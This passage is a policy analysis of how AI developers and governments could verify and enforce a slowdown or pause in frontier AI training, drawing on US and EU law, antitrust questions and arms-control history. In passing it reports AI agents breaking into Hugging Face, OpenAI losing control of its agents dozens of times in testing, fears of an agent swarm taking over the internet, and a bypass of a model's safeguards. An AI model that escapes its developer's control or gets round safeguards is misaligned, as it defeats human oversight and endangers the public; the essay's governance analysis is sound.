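But auditors must be able to detect each step. Dean and Larsen estimate that their audits have a 6-point error, so only a cut of more than 12 points would be unmistakable, because the figures before and after it could each be off by 6. A company cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing could take three steps of about 15 points, and would risk about 0.7 each time.

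An outside adjudicator could decide when every company had met the conditions and tell them all to start. Companies might show it evidence they would never show a rival. The adjudicator, rather than a company with a stake in the answer, would also judge what counts as "strong" evidence. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

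### Does the pledge matter before anyone can verify a pause?

The obvious criticism of the June pledge is that Anthropic can train as fast as it likes without breaking it until a verification system exists. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic as one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier. The pledge's conditions may also go unmet for a long time. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

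The best reply is that the pledge gives people a reason to build the missing monitoring system. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes it as a request that the industry agree on a brake before it needs one. Anyone deciding whether to pay for monitoring has to guess whether developers would pause once it worked. In the assurance game, a move from racing to pausing raises each company's payoff by 2. If monitoring lowers each payoff by 0.3, it is worth building only if it has more than a 15 per cent chance of leading to a pause. A pledge that raised that chance from 10 to 20 per cent would therefore make monitoring worth building.

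This works only if others believe the pledge. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and that makes the pledge harder to believe. His view doesn't strictly contradict the June statement, which also covers slowing down and describes a pause in several countries at once. But someone who read both would have good reason to doubt that Anthropic would agree to a full pause.

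Anthropic could make its pledge more believable by spending money on it. In a June statement published by the Anthropic Institute, the company said the institute would help build the systems a pause would require. An auditor could check how much the institute had spent on that work and whether other developers could use the results.

### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, though not to halt training. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly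 reduce the danger.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That was hardly long enough to negotiate what would trigger a slowdown, how it would end and who would judge it. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

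Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one regardless of what others did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and training. By November, it had started working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps were for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Giving evaluators this access could make conditional pledges easier to use, because the evaluators could tell rivals whether Anthropic had slowed down.

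Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. How much this objection matters depends on which game the companies are playing. If racing alone is worth 3, they mainly need reliable information about each other, which evaluators could provide. If it is worth 5, Karpf is right that information won't be enough.

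### The antitrust obstacle

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their lead lawyer said that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between companies could be catastrophic.

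US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but it generally leaves a company free to slow down on its own. A conditional pledge such as "I will slow down if you do" can look like an offer to make an agreement. An unconditional pledge is legally safer, but it exposes the company to the worst payoff in the assurance game, which is slowing down alone. A common start date or a series of matching cuts would reduce that risk, but would also give plaintiffs better evidence of an agreement.

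Amodei had expected legal difficulties, so his essay asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

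A company can invite evaluators in or publish its safety tests without an agreement with its rivals. Agreeing with them to limit the speed of development is much riskier legally. If a regulator ordered all the companies to slow down, however, they would be following the law and wouldn't need a private agreement.

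## What the law can enforce

A regulator can order a slowdown only if the law gives it that power, and most AI laws so far deal with what developers have already done. Governments can penalise past conduct or false statements about it, but they need a court order or a licensing system to stop planned conduct. These tools differ in who bears the burden of proof, what they must prove, and when.

| Tool | What someone must prove | When | Who must prove it |
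|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for past conduct | The developer broke a duty | After the breach | The government |
| Liability for a false statement | The statement was false or misleading | After the statement | The government, or sometimes investors |
| Court order | Serious harm is likely unless the court acts | Before the harm | Whoever asks for the order |
| Licence | The planned conduct is safe enough | Before the conduct | The developer |

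A licensing requirement gives the government more power than a court order when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether a planned training run is dangerous, a court will probably let it go ahead, but a licensing agency can refuse permission. American drug companies already face a similar requirement, and must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. No US law requires a licence to train an AI model.

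### Breaking a published framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. The attorney general brings the case and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

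SB 53 lets the state enforce some promises that companies wrote for themselves. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a model was dangerous, only that the company didn't follow its framework. If a framework set a deadline for safety tests, a three-day delay like Anthropic's would be easy to prove from the company's records.

However, the developer can amend the framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The change doesn't excuse an earlier breach, but it can remove the obligation from then on. Since 100,000 H100s can pass 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, a developer could drop a limit and finish a run of that size before the public learned of the change.

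Companies can also leave their strongest promises out of the framework that California can enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Dropping the pause commitment two months later therefore did not in itself breach the enforceable framework.

The penalties are also small. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to the bill. A training run like Grok 4's costs about $490 million, so one maximum fine would add 0.2 per cent to that cost. Even certain detection wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain $50 million from a breach, unless the state could prove more than 50 separate violations or the damage to the company's reputation was large.

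New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main difference is a new office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. New York could tighten some requirements this way without passing another law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. But the final version dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the state will depend heavily on what developers report about themselves.

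### False statements about the past and the future

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can likewise sue large developers over false statements, as the New York Law Journal (2025) reports.

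Suppose a company announces that it tested whether its latest model could help someone make biological weapons, and that it will test the next one too. An investigator can check the first statement against the company's records, but the second is harder to call false, even if the company never runs the test. California's Civil Code treats a promise as deceit if the person made it "without any intention of performing it". A company that meant its promise and later changed its mind doesn't meet that definition, so the investigator needs evidence of what the company's leaders intended when they made the promise.

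US securities law also treats forecasts more leniently than reports of past facts. Since 1995 it has protected listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the statements carry meaningful warnings or the investors can't prove that the company knew they were false. This protection doesn't cover a company that misstates how much computing it used last quarter. If companies had to include computing figures in their financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen propose, investors would have a stronger claim over a false report than over a forecast that turned out wrong.

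### Giving notice of a run

The EU AI Act requires developers to provide some information in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will be met. The Act's preamble justifies the early deadline on the grounds that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

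This wording matters in practice. At Grok 4's efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two days. If the two weeks started only then, the run could reach nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But exceeding 10^25 FLOP isn't a violation, and the developer doesn't need permission to start training. The Commission learns from the notice which run to watch, but it still needs evidence of a breach or a serious risk before it can act.

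### Rules that a later government can remove

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation with quarterly reports, which would have covered training planned for the following six months.

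The department never finished the regulation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A month later xAI released Grok 3, whose training compute Epoch AI estimated was above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. Even so, one legislature generally can't stop a later one from changing the law. New York changed the RAISE Act before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

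Under a general federal rule, when Congress repeals a statute, penalties already incurred under it survive unless the repealing law expressly cancels them. A company that broke a federal training limit could therefore still owe the penalty after repeal, but it would be free to exceed that limit in future training.

### Stopping a run before it causes harm

A preliminary injunction is a temporary court order made before trial. To get one from a US federal court, the applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. These are difficult to show for a training run, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The best evidence would be tests of earlier checkpoints and the developer's own forecasts, which the applicant may never have seen.

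Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the popular idea of an AI "kill switch" overlooks a legal problem, which is that someone has to decide what can be interrupted, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

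Perez also used two language models to classify reports of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for informational, economic and social harms was mostly legal authority. For agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, it was mostly the technical ability to stop them.

These incidents involved systems already in use. A training run is in some ways easier to interrupt, because it usually occupies known data centres and the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. Mistakenly stopping a run on 100,000 H100s for two weeks would waste about $67 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The developer might lose much more if a rival overtook it, so a court would still need a good reason to stop the run.

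The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly without an AI law. The Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

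Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. The directive also restricted access to finished models, which is different from stopping a training run. An executive order signed a week earlier stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing new models.

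### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, almost four months after the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It also said that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

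The state has evidence that it could not have had for a planned test, including technical reports and a victim. But even in a case about past events, the evidence can be incomplete. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000. But the court could count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

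Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court restrain a company that "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so an order could govern how OpenAI trains and tests its next models. Bonta can use the July attack to argue that similar harm is likely. A state trying to stop a company with no such record would have to rely much more on predictions.

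### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has proposed two very different powers to act before a disaster. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, a judge in Washington, DC could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as payment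 didn't depend on the results.

The draft's power covers a model's release or use. Even if it covered training, a planned run would rarely meet a test of imminent harm, because the model would not be finished yet. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

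Amodei's outline of 30 November goes much further. It would let the government use a defined administrative process to block internal training as well as releases if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. Under a true licence, though, the developer would have to make its case before starting a run. Amodei's wording gives the government the power to block a run, which could leave the government with the burden of showing that the risk is unacceptable.

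The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. This is easier to check than a general promise to go slowly, because the new model already exists and an evaluator inside the company could check the job logs every week to see what it worked on. But someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. Five updates that each improved a model by 10 per cent would together improve it by 61 per cent, and a developer might argue that none of them was significant.

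Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland expects that it would gain about two weeks if the company continued it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Using a model, Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued.

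### The charge of regulatory capture

Supporters of a legal power to block training argue that it would bind careless companies as well as careful ones and avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement to slow down. Lifland expects judgements about risk to be contested but thinks government control is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points.

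The main political objection is that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it proposes. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, which means a company shaping regulation to serve itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also raised the question of who stood to gain most. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance.

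The concern is reasonable, because compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A $20 million testing programme would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one earning $100 million. California and New York reduce this problem by limiting their heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A new federal law could do the same, though a small company may also be able to train a dangerous model.

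The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how Congress defined it. If every company had to wait after each major improvement to its own models, the leader could keep its lead. But if the rule covered only models that advanced the whole frontier, the leader would wait while its rivals caught up. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of a lead.

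Critics of the leaked bill had a different complaint, that Anthropic was protecting its business by making its own models hard to block. A company could in principle do both, by supporting rules that are costly for newcomers and government powers that are weak over itself. The best evidence of regulatory capture would therefore be in a bill's details, such as which companies it covers, who pays the evaluators and how much the government must prove before it can stop a training run.

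## What arms control shows about binding future behaviour

A government can pass laws to control its own AI companies, but it has no such power over a rival state. For about a century, governments have tried to limit one another's weapons through treaties instead. Some later violated them in secret while claiming to comply. Others openly withdrew, often under a clause that allowed it. Inspectors can detect secret violations, but they can't prevent a government from withdrawing.

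### Promises abandoned openly

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they signed no agreement to pause. In August 1959 the Americans and the British extended their pauses to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it wouldn't test again until another country did, as Time reported. When the extension ran out, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to announce any test in advance. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and on a literal reading the Soviet pledge lapsed that day.

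On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* put the series at about 50 tests and reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found the Soviet Union catching up in many areas. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. The White House complained in a statement (published by The American Presidency Project) that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning" after a great deal of preparation.

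The moratorium did not end through secret cheating, since other countries could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere. But the Americans had failed to foresee the decision to resume testing, so in early 1962 President Kennedy said that any future agreement would need inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect the tests.

Governments could expect much more warning of violations under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their battleships. Japan was allowed only three fifths as much tonnage as Britain or the United States. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the treaty had no inspectors and didn't need them. Shipyards built these enormous ships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear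 of a new one. Spies could miss a small excess in a ship's weight, but governments thought so small a violation mattered little.

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so the limits ended in December 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size and entered service in December 1941. Rivals therefore had seven years between Japan's notice and the first ship that far exceeded the limits.

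The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed after the United States left it, although Iran had been complying. Iran had accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump left the deal in May 2018, objecting that some of the limits would expire and that it didn't cover missiles. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal had allowed 3.67 per cent. Better inspections in Iran couldn't have saved the deal, because they wouldn't have kept the United States in it.

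### New START and what followed

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, according to The Kyiv Independent. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments agreed in 2021.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reports. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while the United States was supporting Ukraine. He didn't formally withdraw, and he promised to respect the caps. The Biden administration also stayed within them but took some countermeasures, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

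In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's caps for a year after it expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

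Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The United States wanted a broader treaty that would cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

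Lavrov's statement is a conditional pledge without a verification system, so Russia must judge with its own satellites and spies whether the condition still holds. The pledge could also fail quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could race ahead by loading more warheads onto missiles it already has. A country that pauses AI training but keeps its data centres running could similarly resume training quickly.

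### Promises broken in secret

Governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no permanent inspection body. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed.

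Accusations continue, and nobody has the authority to settle them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, while Russia accuses the United States of violating it at laboratories in Ukraine.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger checks. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. Inspections continued until 2001, as scheduled.

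In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a new cruise missile. Dan Coats later explained, as US director of national intelligence, how Russia had allegedly hidden the violation. He said Russia first tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then tested it over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and said the missile couldn't fly that far.

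The United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after making the accusation. Inspectors had proved the old missiles were gone, but that couldn't stop a later Russian government from building a new one. The delay also fits Iklé's warning that detecting a violation doesn't provide a response to it.

North Korea both cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and withdrew from it. After inspectors found in 1992 that its plutonium declaration didn't match their samples, it announced that it would leave. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of that notice left. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, arguing that it only had to serve the remaining day. Finke notes that many other members have never recognised the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

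These cases suggest that better inspections can turn secret cheating into open withdrawal. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it requires only three months' notice. A government that wants biological weapons can stay in and hide them, avoiding the political damage of leaving. A government that expects inspectors to catch it has more reason to leave. If it leaves openly, its rivals at least know that they need to respond.

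### Withdrawal clauses

A treaty usually specifies how a member may leave. If it doesn't, then under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a member generally can't withdraw on its own, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A member can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if the change was unforeseen and transforms its obligations.

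Arms treaties commonly let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The state has to give its reasons, but nobody has to agree with them. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, because it wanted protection from terrorists and what President George W. Bush called rogue states.

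| Agreement | Notice required | Who ended it | Time from notice to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | None | Soviet Union, 1961 | 2 days |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, 1934 | 2 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2001 | 6 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea left, 2003 | 1 day, by its own count |
| Iran nuclear deal | None | United States, 2018 | Immediate, with sanctions returning within 6 months |
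| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2019 | 6 months |
| New START | 3 months | Nobody (it expired in 2026) | No notice given |

A state can also get around a notice period by suspending its obligations. The United States did this with the INF Treaty as soon as it gave notice in February 2019, and Russia followed within a day. Neither country considered itself bound by the limits during the six-month notice period.

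Governments accept withdrawal clauses because they are more willing to sign a treaty they can leave. Finke applies this reasoning to AI, starting from a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Finke suggests that the agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and let members withdraw after extraordinary events if they give four months' notice.

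The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave before the outsider was ready to train. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

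Four months would be less reassuring if the country leaving the agreement already had the data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10^26 FLOP about three weeks after the notice period ended. It could also prepare its code and data during the notice period without breaking the agreement. Rivals could prepare too, but only if they had kept chips and engineers ready. They would also need inspectors to stay until the last day, and a suspension like the one in 2019 would prevent that.

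### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to agree on how much checking is enough. In the test-ban talks that began in 1958, the main technical problem was that instruments couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared the visits would be used for spying.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on how many inspections a test ban would allow each year. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three in 1960, when the United States had suggested 20, but withdrew the offer the next year. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped the absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962. Moscow again offered two or three,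 and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its proposal to seven.

Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50 and 81 per cent. Whether three inspections are enough depends on how many tests a cheat would need and how much risk the other side will accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both three and seven political judgements. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

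Opponents of the ban also emphasised ways to evade it, such as setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. Daley notes that this was a real possibility, but that its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and how well a cheat could hide the digging.

The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections on 15 July 1963. The three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more than a thousand tests underground.

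### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that would prove a state's compliance may also reveal how to defeat that state. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain the rarity, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned.

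In their model, a state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded | 0.21 (the minimum) |
| S | Shared benefit of the agreement | 1 |
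| G | Gain from having the new weapon, compared with being punished | 4 |
| k | Cost of arming | 0.1 |
| δ | Value of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |

With these illustrative values, the inspecting state has to detect at least 21 per cent of attempts to arm secretly. For a faster weapon, with which secret arming is twice as likely to succeed in each period, the minimum rises to 61 per cent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for 50 per cent detection, the two sides could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

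Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for nearly 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which they could watch from outside, but couldn't agree to limit armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military supplies had fallen.

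Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at the presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so the government had reason to keep inspectors out even when it had no weapons programmes to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI auditor who treats every refusal as a sign of guilt, as Shavit proposes, could make the same mistake.

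Negotiators sometimes found inspection methods that revealed less. In the early talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. It dropped the idea after realising that Soviet inspectors could then visit its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, American equipment could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles.

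The theory is better at explaining which agreements governments sign than how those agreements end. Japan left the naval treaty without any dispute over inspections, and the United States left the Iran deal while the inspections were working. Both sides also have to want an agreement before they can work out how to enforce it, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the United States and Russia don't seem seriously open to a new one.

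### Do states keep their promises?

Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, they save effort by following settled rules, and their officials feel some obligation to obey. When states do break treaties, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change old practices. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help, and thought punishment was burdensome and seldom worked. They supported this view with examples but treated it as a working assumption, since nobody can count every time a state obeys a treaty.

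Some failures by AI companies fit this account. For example, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then set a more realistic deadline, which probably achieved more than a fine would have.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance may only show that states promise what they would do anyway. The paper measures an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a larger punishment to hold. If states sign mostly shallow agreements, observers will see high compliance and little punishment, and may wrongly conclude that punishment is unnecessary.

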